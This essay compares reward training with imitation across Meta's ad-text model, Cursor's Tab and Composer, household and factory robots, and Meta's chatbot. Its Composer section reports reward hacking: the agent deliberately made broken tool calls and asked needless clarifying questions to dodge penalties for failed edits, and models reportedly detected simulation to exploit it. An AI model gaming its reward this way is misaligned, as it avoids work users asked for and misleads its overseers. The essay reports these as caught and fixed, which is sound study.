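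Clicks are also only a proxy for sales. Jiang and colleagues used them because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal. If the new wording attracts people who are merely curious, a fall in the bookshop's sales per click from 2% to 1.87% would cancel the whole benefit. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes fine-tuning on A/B tests, where a firm shows different versions to randomly chosen users, as the standard way to make marketing text engaging. Such fine-tuning risks producing clickbait. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, it raised the share of generated headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%.

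Comparing two ads that differ only in wording may not isolate the wording's effect on readers. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026) found in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* that personalised wording can shift an ad's delivery toward its intended audience by up to 8% without any change in the targeting instructions. One ad may therefore outperform the other partly because the platform showed it to people who were more likely to click. The advertiser benefits either way, but the reward model may be learning what the delivery system responds to as well as what readers like.

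### Would copying the best ads have been enough?

An obvious and cheaper alternative is to fine-tune the model on only the ads that drew the most clicks, though this is still a form of reward training. Neither the paper by Jiang and colleagues nor its supplement includes a comparison with this method.

Training a model to imitate the ads with the highest click rates overall would probably work badly, because those ads would come disproportionately from industries where people click a lot. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (2025) describes a similar problem with headlines, where a trend over time can affect both what a firm writes and how readers respond. Meta could avoid much of this bias by keeping only the winner of each matched pair.

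Three Chinese companies have run live tests that come closer to an answer. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that writes product titles at Alibaba. *RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes one that writes search ads at Baidu, with predicted conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants) as part of its reward. *CutAgent* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained to plan advertising videos at the retailer JD.com.

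| Test | Measure | Copying high-click examples | Training on a score or preferences | Relative lead over copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Clicks, against human-written titles | +0.92% | +4.76% | 3.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Conversions per showing, against an older model | +5.25% | +9.19% | 3.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Click-through rate | 1.76% | 2.05% | 16% |

*Results of live tests on three advertising platforms. The last column is calculated from the two before it.*

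The Alibaba test is the most informative because the competing methods used the same click data. Before any training on clicks, the system's titles did 0.6% worse than human ones. After it was trained to copy the best generated title for each product, they did 0.92% better. Direct preference optimisation, which makes a winning text more probable relative to a losing one without a separate reward model, increased the advantage to 3.48%. Giving more weight to large and repeatable wins increased it to 4.76%. Imitation may have done less well because it discards the information in the losing titles.

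Preference training did not always work this well. In an earlier attempt with less varied titles and noisier data, Chen and colleagues' preference-trained model beat the human title on only 42.1% of products. After they fully deployed the improved method in late 2024, the gain over human titles was 1.11%, compared with 4.76% in the test.

The other two comparisons are less well controlled. Baidu's older model had also trained on high-click ads, so the 5.25% gain from replacing it can't be attributed simply to copying good ads. Huang and colleagues selected the top 20% of ads across all 43 product categories together, although they note that click rates vary widely by category. Their reward model ranked ads within each category, and selecting the top ads the same way might have narrowed the 16% lead. The untrained model's click rate was 1.12%, so copying still achieved most of the improvement.

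On this evidence, copying Meta's best past ads would probably have closed only part of the 6.7% gap. A developer who rules out any selection by results would have to give up even that partial gain, because picking the best ads means selecting by results.

When Wang and colleagues added predicted conversions to a reward that otherwise covered only length and format, the conversion score rose from 0.128 to 0.450. But diversity fell from 0.478 to 0.211, and a measure of accuracy, relevance and compliance fell from 0.881 to 0.658. Separate rewards for those qualities restored them, but the conversion score dropped back to 0.203 in the final system. This system went live and produced the 9.19% gain.

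### Keeping the reward outside the model

Meta has kept using clicks to improve marketing text. Nikulkov (2025) presented AdLlama's method to software engineers in November 2025, in *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning*, and Meta still offers Text Generation, according to its *Ads and Commerce* documentation. But a later Meta system uses click data without changing the weights of the model that writes the text.

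*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a general-purpose language model with frozen weights writes variations on a human-written text. A separate model, trained on the advertiser's past experiments, ranks the variations, and the language model receives the ranking and writes a second batch. People review the candidates, then a live test gradually sends more traffic to those that seem to be performing best.

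In a test on a promotional email with 5.1 million recipients, the best AI-written version had an open rate 45.1% higher than that of the best human-written version. This comparison favors the AI, which had 40 entries to the humans' 10. The six best emails were all AI-written, but that would happen about a quarter of the time if both groups were equally good. Lee and colleagues do not report sales.

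The ranking model's favourite finished 43rd out of 50, and none of the AI-written emails in its top ten beat the best human version, so the live test was needed to find the winners. A company that trains its writing model only by imitation could run such tests too, and get some of the benefit of rewards without training the model on them. Live testing suits an advertiser with millions of recipients and a long record of experiments. A small bookshop has neither, but AdLlama can offer it wording shaped by millions of comparisons from other people's ads.

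## Cursor's code suggestions and coding agent: rewards from live users

Meta trained AdLlama once, on records of old ads, whereas Cursor has trained two of the models in its code editor on the reactions of live users. Tab suggests a programmer's next edit as they type, and Composer is a coding agent that works from a written request.

### When to suggest nothing

Tab makes a prediction every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. If the editor shows the prediction, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Wrong suggestions are distracting, and even a more capable model would still make some. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain point out in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the code written so far sometimes contains too little information to predict what the programmer will do next. Tab should show nothing in those cases.

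Records of what programmers typed are a poor guide to when a model should make a suggestion. Some edit always comes next in such a record, so a model that copies it always has something to propose. Copying the wrong records can also make a model too hesitant, as GitHub found when it trained a model to do the same job in Copilot, a rival to Cursor. GitHub first trained on pull requests, the finished changes that programmers submit for review. These contained almost no cases in which the right move was to leave the code alone, and they left out abandoned edits and the order in which people had worked. The resulting model still often suggested nothing, was reluctant to touch unfinished code, and did worse than a general model with no special training. GitHub then recorded editing sessions by volunteers inside the company, and SFT on those sessions produced a model that beat the general ones.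 Even so, GitHub concluded that SFT could teach the model what a good suggestion was but could not explicitly teach it what made a suggestion bad.

The editor could use an imitator's own probabilities to decide when to hide a suggestion, for example when the model gives its best guess only a 10% chance of being what the programmer types next. This is only a partial solution, because programmers accept text that they would not have typed themselves, such as a loop written slightly differently. Any exact ten-line passage also has a tiny probability, even when the programmer would gladly accept it. A company can learn how often people accept suggestions at a given level of confidence only by showing them some and counting how many they accept.

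### Tab's reward and its results

Jackson and colleagues used RL to train Tab on those reactions. Suppose Cursor wants a suggestion to appear only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. It can set a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25.$$

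At a 20% chance of acceptance, the average reward is −0.05, so training makes Tab more likely to show nothing. At 30%, it is +0.05, so training makes the suggestion more likely. Cursor can move the break-even point to any threshold $t$ by setting the rewards at $1-t$ for an accepted suggestion and $-t$ for a rejected one. Nobody has to estimate $p$ for each suggestion, although Jackson and colleagues presume that the model learns to do something similar internally.

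Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size, with good reason. *The road to better completions* reports that GitHub originally tuned Copilot to maximise its acceptance rate, and found that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts the characters that programmers accept and then keep.

The policy gradient is correct only for suggestions that come from the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version to users before it can compute the next update. Releasing a version and collecting the reactions took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day. Tab handled over 400 million requests a day, or roughly 25 to 33 million per round. Chaudhry's small RL experiment drew fresh samples 300 times. The same number of rounds would take Tab about three weeks.

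The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher accept rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before but were interrupted less often. If they had accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they would now accept about 25 of 79 and reject 54 instead of 75. Jackson and colleagues do not describe how they compared the models or how Cursor had trained the old one, so other changes may account for some of the difference.

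### Filters, graders and GitHub's results

A company can also leave the model that writes suggestions unchanged and train a small separate model to decide which ones to show. According to Jackson and colleagues, Parth Thakkar found in 2022 that GitHub Copilot worked this way. It calculated a score from 11 features, including the programming language, whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and the characters just before the cursor. If the score was below 15%, Copilot showed nothing. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score was probably the predicted chance that the user would accept the suggestion.

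A filter suits a developer who wants to train the writing model by imitation alone, because users' reactions never change what that model writes. Jackson and colleagues consider it a viable solution, but they preferred to train Tab itself, which could draw on what the larger model already represents about the code and would stop producing the bad suggestions in the first place. They don't report comparing the two approaches. Because the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, a very good filter on the old model could in principle have produced the same figures. It would have had to remove 21 of every 100 suggestions while keeping almost all the ones programmers wanted, which would be hard to do with 11 features.

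GitHub got similar figures without live rewards. After training several models with SFT, it turned to RL, with rewards from a large reasoning model that graded each suggestion against written criteria. GitHub's staff revised the criteria as they found new kinds of unhelpful edit. To make the model suggest edits less often, they added more training examples in which the right edit was no edit, and adjusted the threshold for showing a suggestion. Users influenced the model through GitHub's decisions, since their feedback guided almost every change. Before choosing which model to release, GitHub tested the best candidates on a small share of real requests to see how often people accepted or hid the suggestions.

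| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab, 2025 | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April 2025 | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May 2025 | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November 2025 | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

*Change from the model that each release replaced. The last column is calculated from the two before it.*

GitHub's May release looks almost the same as Cursor's. GitHub doesn't say how it trained each release, but it built several models with SFT alone, so the earlier releases may have been trained without a reward. The two products started from different acceptance rates, so we can't tell from the figures which one interrupts people less. But the figures make it hard to argue that only live rewards can teach a model when not to make a suggestion. Imitation can also teach this if someone collects examples where the right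 answer is to do nothing.

A company that chooses between finished models by users' reactions is also selecting by results, but slowly. GitHub tested nearly thirty candidate models over the summer of 2025, and none was good enough to replace the May model.

Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024) describes a method between GitHub's and Cursor's. Augment Code, another maker of coding assistants, trained a reward model on how developers edited their code and then used it for RL. The data came from its own staff and from users who had opted in, and included no customers' code. On the company's internal benchmark, this improved accuracy about as much as doubling the model's size. That is a substantial advantage over SFT alone, although a benchmark cannot show whether users would notice it.

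### Composer's five-hour cycle

Cursor trains Composer, its coding model, mostly in simulation. It sets up a coding problem on a virtual machine that resembles a user's computer, has the model attempt it several times, and reinforces the better attempts. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the agent. In March 2026 they described a further stage of training in which real users supply the reward.

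Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, computes a change to all the weights, and runs a set of tests to check whether the new version has become worse at anything. If the results are good, Cursor releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, so, as with Tab, the data come from the current model or one very close to it. The reward is noisy, and each update needs a large batch of sessions to make progress.

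Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5. Edits that stayed in the user's codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency, the time users wait, fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, 800 surviving edits out of 1,000 would become about 818, and 100 dissatisfied messages would become about 97. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting levels or margins of error.

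Latency improved most, and it is the measure for which Cursor least needs its users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company discourages wasted effort in simulation, by subtracting a penalty

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)},$$

where $x$ combines the tokens, tool calls and turns that an attempt used, and $k$ and $q$ set the shape of the curve. With $k=1$ and $q=0.5$, an extra unit of effort costs three times as much at the start as it does after eight units. The model therefore learns to be quick on easy requests without giving up on hard ones.

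Composer 1.5 had already been trained with RL when the live test began. When Cursor announced its partnership with SpaceX, it said it had increased RL more than twentyfold between the first Composer and version 1.5. The A/B test therefore measures what live rewards add to simulated ones, but not what either would add to a model trained only to imitate programmers.

Composer has probably gained much more from other training than from its users' reactions. On CursorBench, a benchmark drawn from the work of Cursor's own engineers, Composer 2 scored 61.3, while Kimi K2.5, the open model Cursor built it from, scored 36.0. Cursor first trained Kimi further to predict the next token in a large body of code, which is imitation, and then applied RL in simulated sessions. The report does not divide the gain between the two stages, but in an experiment on a smaller model, more training on code led to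 higher rewards in an identical RL run afterwards, so imitation helped the RL.

### Why users cannot replace the simulation

In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, a podcast from the weeks after Composer 2's launch, the interviewer asked why Cursor did not simply train on its users. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, answered that live training was inefficient and left expensive chips idle while Cursor waited for new data. A model also has to be good before live training can start, because nobody will use a bad one long enough to provide feedback.

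Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, the company that ran the model during training, added that a simulation allows many attempts at the same task. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.75. Each success then scores 0.25 above the average and each failure 0.75 below it, so each failure affects the model more than each success. A live user makes a request only once, so if they are happy with the result, Cursor can't tell whether the model did well or the task was easy. And if the model tries something strange, a paying customer has to put up with it. Dzhulgakov called live training the "cherry on top", and Cassano hoped it would one day play a big part.

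Longer tasks will make the cycle harder to run. When Jackson and colleagues wrote, users usually responded within an hour of an edit. If an agent works alone for six hours and the cycle takes five, the weights will change before the agent finishes, and its reward will apply to an old version of the model. Cassano expected Cursor to have to lengthen the cycle for this reason. Jackson and colleagues think better feedback will partly compensate, since a user who comes back to a finished piece of work can judge all of it.

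### Higher scores for doing less

An agent acts by calling tools, such as a command to read a file. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made a broken call, so Composer could avoid the negative reward for failing a task by making one. Suppose success earns 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 30% chance of success, a genuine attempt earns −0.4 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Training made genuine attempts less likely on tasks that Composer would probably fail, which made broken calls more likely, and Composer began to make them deliberately. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

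Part of Composer's reward also depended on the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it didn't write. So it began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward kept favoring them no matter how often Composer asked. Without intervention, the share of responses containing an edit would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

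Both hacks let Composer get a reward of zero where trying would have earned less. Cursor deliberately gave Tab the same option, because a programmer who is typing hasn't asked for anything and loses little if no suggestion appears. But someone who has asked an agent to fix a bug does lose something when it avoids the work. The second hack also makes the A/B result harder to interpret, since a model that avoids difficult edits will have a larger share of its edits survive. The fall in messages from dissatisfied users is some evidence that this was not the main reason for the improvement.

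Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training, where a model can exploit a flaw at any point from data collection to reward calculation. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in simulation just gets a higher score, whereas live users who need their work done will object, so each attempted hack effectively becomes a bug report.

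Cursor's own example of the clarifying questions only partly supports this. Cursor caught the problem by tracking how often Composer edited code, which doesn't require anyone to complain, and the same kind of monitoring works in simulation. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature missing from a program. In one case it recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface. Cursor found and diagnosed both with automated monitoring tools.

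Users also notice some faults much sooner than others. They will soon tire of an agent that keeps asking questions, but they may never notice a security hole in code that runs as expected. An edit that nobody rereads will persist in the codebase and look like a success. Jackson and colleagues write that a higher reward means a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. It is doubtful that a reward based on surviving edits and follow-up messages does so.

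Live training has one clear advantage, which is that the model trains in the same setting where it is used. Cassano said that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulated environment, and then tries tricks that earn a better reward there.

### After the purchase by SpaceX

SpaceX has bought Cursor since Cursor published these results. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* traces the deal to April 2026, when the two companies began training models together. By then, SpaceX had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI, later renamed SpaceXAI. The purchase, for $60 billion in SpaceX shares, closed on 14 August. Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026) reports that the companies have combined their product and model teams. On 30 November the editor took the name Grok Build, previously the name of SpaceX's own coding tool. It still offers models from Anthropic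 and Google, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026).

It is unclear whether the live updates continue. In the podcast, Cassano confirmed that Cursor was still shipping a new version every few hours. But in its May 2026 announcement of Composer 2.5, Cursor attributes the improvement to other things, including 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. Cursor also describes a way to correct a single mistake in a long session without relying on the final score. It inserts a short hint where the model went wrong, such as a list of the tools that exist, and then trains the model without the hint to match the probabilities it produces with the hint.

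Composer 2.5 was competitive. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* cites independent tests in which the model scored 63 on an index of coding tasks, compared with 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at their highest settings. A task cost $0.44 with the fast version of Composer 2.5 and $4.14 with Opus. Cassano attributes Composer's low cost to specialisation, since a model that only has to write software inside Cursor can be smaller. A rival that gave up live rewards could still specialise in this way and keep its simulated rewards.

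The models that Cursor has since built with SpaceXAI learn from users in another way. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, describes training on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which record how developers and agents work with code. Training a model to predict these records is imitation, although some of the work it imitates was done by earlier agents. The model was then trained with RL. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* mentions "human and synthetic reward signals" but doesn't specify whether the human signals came from live use.

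Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.6* describes a similar sequence, in which Grok 4.5 rewrote the SFT examples before RL on a wide range of tasks. According to Cursor's *Presentamos Grok 4.7*, the RL run for Grok 4.7 was longer and gave more weight to problems that take many hours. A five-hour live cycle is least suited to tasks of that length. Cursor mentions no live updates in any of these announcements.

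Access to users' work is not guaranteed either. In July 2026, before the change of name, a security researcher reported that SpaceX's original Grok Build tool was uploading much more of customers' code than its tasks required. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company promised to delete all the user data it had received. The company also said that it never keeps code from customers who have signed agreements against data retention. Such limits deprive a developer of both programmers' edits and their reactions, so they restrict imitation as much as live rewards.

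## Household and factory robots corrected by people

Cursor's users correct its models while doing their own work. Companies that train robots usually have to pay operators to watch the robot and take over when it makes a mistake, so their corrections are scarcer and cost more. Physical Intelligence, which develops AI models for robots, built a training method called RECAP around such operators. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and the model trained with it.

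The model, π∗0.6, is a vision-language-action model. It takes images from three cameras and a request such as "make me an espresso", and sends commands to two robot arms 50 times a second. Its general training used tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. RECAP then improves it on one task at a time.

### How RECAP works

The robot first learns the task from demonstrations. It then attempts the task hundreds of times, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. During some attempts, an operator stands by and takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake. As with DAgger, this produces examples of how to recover from the robot's own mistakes.

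A second network, the value function, learns from all these attempts to predict how the current one will end. Every step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large penalty, so in an attempt that is going well the value $V(o_t)$ is minus the number of steps left. RECAP compares the prediction at one moment with the prediction 50 steps later, which is about a second at the robot's control rate:

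$$A_t=\sum_{k=t}^{t+49} r_k+V(o_{t+50})-V(o_t).$$

This quantity is the advantage of the action taken at time $t$. Suppose the robot is folding a shirt and the value function predicts 3,000 more steps. If it predicts 2,900 one second (50 steps) later, the advantage is −50 − 2,900 + 3,000 = 50, because one second of work has cut the predicted remaining time by two seconds. If the robot misses its grasp and the prediction is still 3,000, the advantage is −50. RECAP marks actions with an advantage above a threshold as positive and the rest as negative. Amin and colleagues usually set the threshold so that about 40% of the data from the robot's attempts is positive.

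The model then trains on everything, good and bad, with the mark $I$ as an extra input:

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(a\mid o,\ell,I)\big],$$

where $a$ is the recorded action, $o$ is what the robot observed and $\ell$ is the instruction. (Training leaves the mark out 30% of the time, so the model also learns to act without it.) This is the SFT objective with one more line of text in the input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". When the robot goes to work, the input always contains the positive line.

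Suppose the robot picks up shirts by the collar 30% of the time and by the hem 70% of the time. If 80% of the collar grasps and 20% of the hem grasps earn a positive mark, collar grasps make up 0.24/0.38, or 63%, of the positive examples. A model that has learned the data perfectly will then choose the collar 63% of the time when the input has the positive line. In principle, copying only the positive actions would have the same effect. RECAP therefore resembles the filter on accepted support drafts, except that it marks single moments instead of whole outputs and also learns from the moments without a positive mark.

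Keeping the failures seems to matter in practice. Amin and colleagues trained a robot on the same data with a method that copies actions but gives more weight to those with higher advantage, which they describe as a kind of filtered imitation. The robot folded T-shirts and shorts with a reasonable success rate, but much more slowly than with RECAP. PPO also fell well short of RECAP.

RECAP is reward training, since the outcomes of attempts determine the marks, but it also uses imitation. Every action in an operator's correction gets a positive mark whatever the value function predicts, and so do the demonstrations that first teach the task. Amin and colleagues say this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but it means that an operator's hesitant correction gets the same mark as the robot's best actions.

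Unlike corrections, the value function can score an action by its later consequences. Physical Intelligence's announcement, *π∗0.6* (2025), gives the example of a robot that grips an espresso machine's portafilter, the handle that holds the coffee, at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. A good value function can lower the score of the grip itself. Proponents of imitation want to keep this kind of scoring out of training.

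### Laundry, espresso and cardboard boxes

Amin and colleagues measured success rate and throughput (successes per hour). The table compares the final model with an earlier version that had learned from demonstrations but had not yet trained on its own attempts.

| Task and time limit | Attempts used for training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts, 200 seconds | 300 in each of two rounds, with no corrections | Throughput up by about 50%, success above 90% |
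| Fold varied laundry, tested on a button-up shirt, 500 seconds | 450 unaided, 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Make a double espresso, 200 seconds | 414 unaided, 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Fold, label and stack a box, 600 seconds | 600 unaided and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled, with about 90% success at folding and at labelling |

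*Results of RECAP, as reported by Amin and colleagues.*

Throughput on the box task fell after the first round and rose only after the second. The final model made espresso for 13 hours straight, and it assembled boxes that a factory used to package chocolates.

None of the baselines learned from corrections alone. Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with two earlier models trained by supervised learning, with π∗0.6 before and after the demonstrations, and with two other ways of learning from the same data. On espresso and varied laundry, the robot received corrections and rewards together, so the doubling cannot be attributed to either. The T-shirt result separates the two more clearly, because no operator intervened and the robot still became about 50% more productive by learning from its own labelled attempts.

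The evidence from a test on a single fault is less clear. The robot often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down, and two rounds of RECAP brought its success rate to 97%. The paper's main text says this took no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same test.

### Can operators make a robot faster?

Amin and colleagues doubt that human corrections are enough because taking over from the robot disrupts its attempt, even expert operators are inconsistent, and corrections do not improve subtle qualities such as speed.

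The doubt about speed is only partly right. In *SOP* (2026), a team at the robot maker AgiBot had 10 two-armed robots restock groceries, fold laundry and assemble boxes for three hours. The robots shared one model, which the team updated throughout using human-gated DAgger (HG-DAgger). In this method, an operator decides when to take over, and the model learns to copy the recorded motions without a value function. The robots reached success rates of 94%, 96% and 98% on the three kinds of task and completed roughly twice as many attempts per hour. RECAP did less well in the same system, with the widest gap on groceries.

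The robots became faster because they stopped repeating mistakes, such as missing a grasp several times in a row when folding laundry. Once those mistakes are gone, copying an operator does not teach a robot to move faster than the operator. Amin and colleagues reached this limit with T-shirts. After the demonstrations, the robot was reliable but slow, and corrections became hard to give as it approached the operator's speed. They raised the threshold for positive data so that only about 10% qualified, which favored the robot's quickest progress. Remote-control equipment that let people work faster would raise the limit but not remove it.

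*SOP* also shows that corrections can improve a model much more than additional demonstrations. Adding 80 hours of demonstrations to one model's training raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of live training with corrections raised the same model's rate from 57.1% to 80.0%. The training data included the robots' unaided runs as well as the operators' motions, so people did not supply all the examples.

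### Interruptions and inconsistent operators

An operator has to recognise when to take over and then produce a good movement from wherever the robot's arms are. Better equipment could help with both. *SimPT* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) avoided both difficulties by working in simulation. When a simulated robot failed, the software returned it to a saved moment in the attempt, and a scripted planner tried to finish the task from there. If the planner failed too, the software tried an earlier moment.

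With these corrections, HG-DAgger succeeded in 82.1% of trials across seven tasks, compared with 67.3% after demonstrations alone. RECAP reached 76.5% on data from the same collection. Wang and colleagues suggest that RECAP's value function overfitted because it had few attempts to learn from. Smoothing the function's predictions and taking them from networks that had not trained on the same attempts raised RECAP to 79.4%, still below the 82.1% that HG-DAgger reached by simple copying.

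The planner had the exact position of every simulated object and was not subject to fatigue, so the result is a best case for corrections. Some of the benefit may carry over to real robots. Wang and colleagues also tested FlowPRO, a method designed for people who intervene and roll the robot back before correcting it. Rolling back can undo a badly folded shirt but not spilled coffee.

Inconsistency among human corrections is harder to prevent by design. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained 16 AgiBot robots on eight tasks, four of which took three to five minutes each. On those long tasks, HG-DAgger raised the average score only from 0.68 to 0.73, where 1 means the robot completed every step cleanly. The score for brewing tea fell from 0.64 to 0.60. The team thinks variation among human corrections is a likely reason, and that corrections cover too few of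 the situations a robot can get into. They did not compare consistent operators with inconsistent ones, but the strong results with a scripted corrector fit the explanation that variation matters. Their own method, online RL with a value function that predicts a range of possible outcomes instead of an average, scored 0.91.

### When the operators are the ceiling

In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), six human operators made 20 attempts each at five tasks, such as charging a phone and packing one in its box with its accessories, and succeeded about 81% of the time. After training on demonstrations alone, the robots averaged 36.3%, and after HG-DAgger they averaged 81.0%.

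This is close to what the demonstrator ceiling predicts, but only on average. On phone charging, for example, the robots succeeded 60% of the time and the operators about 72%. Much of the ceiling probably comes from the equipment. People rarely fail to plug in a charger with their own hands, but these operators were controlling a robot's grippers. Better controls might therefore improve the operators and, through them, the robots.

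The researchers then stopped collecting human movements. People labelled each attempt a success or a failure, and the robots trained by ordinary supervised learning on their own successful attempts. The method gave extra weight to moments in those attempts that resembled the seconds before a failure. If one robot dropped a phone case, the shared model would train more on what other robots had done in a similar position before succeeding. Average success rose to 97.3%. With 96 robots learning to pack phones, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, which cut failures from about one box in five to one in 60.

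Like the filter on accepted support drafts, this is reward training, because people's verdicts selected every example.

| Test | After demonstrations | HG-DAgger | RECAP | Newer method using outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning while Deploying*, four shorter tasks | 84% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| *Learning while Deploying*, four long tasks | 68% | 73% | 77% | 91% |
| *SimPT*, seven simulated tasks | 67% | 82% | 77% | 79% |
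| *Learning from Fleet Experience*, five tasks | 36% | 81% | 86% | 97% |

*Average success rates, or average scores for the long tasks. In the last row, RECAP and the newer method both started from the robots that HG-DAgger had trained.*

RECAP has no clear lead over corrections in these tests. The two are level on shorter tasks, RECAP is somewhat better on long ones, and corrections do better in simulation. The rival teams implemented RECAP themselves, and in the last row it had only one round of training, so Physical Intelligence's own version might do better. The newer methods are stronger evidence for rewards, because they clearly beat corrections in two of the three studies. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the HG-DAgger robots in *Learning while Deploying* trained on successful attempts, which means outcomes had already influenced the baseline.

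Copying a robot's own successes does not always help. *DistAL* (O'Mahoney and Havoutis, 2026) tested this in simulation with a fixed set of 50 attempts per task, and the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 74.8%. The fleet, by contrast, kept collecting new attempts with the latest model, and its training emphasised some successes over others. Chaudhry's filtering of a language model's answers also needed fresh samples to work.

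O'Mahoney and Havoutis also tested rewards on a real robot without any corrections. A RECAP-style reward for success raised the average on two tasks, removing a pen lid and unplugging a cable, from 44% to 60%. Adding a reward at every step for camera images that looked like those in the original training data raised it to 69.5%. They note that a robot could in principle collect this added reward by lingering in familiar positions without finishing the job, so they kept the large penalty for failure.

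### The price of an operator

Corrections can produce a useful robot, so their commercial value depends partly on their cost. An expert may have to watch dozens of hours of attempts to step in at the right moments, which a company can afford much more easily with 10 robots than with 96. Learning from outcomes also takes labour, because somebody has to judge each attempt and put the phone and its accessories back on the table. But that person doesn't need to be good at controlling a robot or react within a second. Rewards therefore make a robot company's training more competitive even where corrections would eventually produce an equally good robot.

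In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey from November, Kadam and Parsa (2026) say that supervised fine-tuning is still the default way to adapt these models to a particular robot, and that RL from deployment has only recently become practical at scale. The delivery company Meituan has implemented both approaches. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) describes a version of HG-DAgger that weights all retained examples equally, and a version of RECAP whose value function learns from failures while the robot's model trains only on successes.

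Some robots already do paid work without being fully reliable. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports that π0.6, the model from which Physical Intelligence developed π∗0.6, ran a laundry robot at a real cleaner's without help 92% of the time. Physical Intelligence also quotes a company that packs online orders as saying that throughput and reliability improved with each generation from π0 to π0.6. The base versions of π0.5 and π0.6 learned by supervised training, but the robots at these businesses may have had further training, so neither case shows that imitation alone was enough.

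A laundry robot that needs help 8% of the time gives its maker a steady supply of corrections, but the supply shrinks as the robot improves. If it needed help only 1% of the time, an hour of work would contain 36 seconds of human movement to copy instead of nearly five minutes. The maker could still use the other 59 minutes to see which shirts the robot folded well and how long each one took.

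## Social chatbots and ChatGPT: training on approval from users

A robot's operator shows the robot what it should have done. Chatbot users rarely do the same, because they would have to write the chatbot's replies as well as their own messages. They occasionally press a heart or a thumbs-up, and some return the next day. To train by imitation alone, a developer would have to pay people to write good replies.

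### Turning hearts into a reward

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general chatbot, can press and hold a reply to leave a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. They do so for about one reply in a thousand. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model to get more Love reactions.

They chose hearts over thumbs-up partly because hearts were more strongly correlated with continued use. If a new user's share of hearted replies on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. But people who already like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and also come back more, so a model that gets more hearts won't necessarily keep more users.

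Meta next trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts. It estimates the chance that the user will leave a heart, based on the reply and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. Given one reply that got a heart and one that didn't, it scores the first higher about 85% of the time. The figure for AdLlama's reward model was only 57%, but that model compared two texts for the same ad, whereas P[Love] can also use the context, since a user who has just said thank you may well leave a heart whatever the reply.

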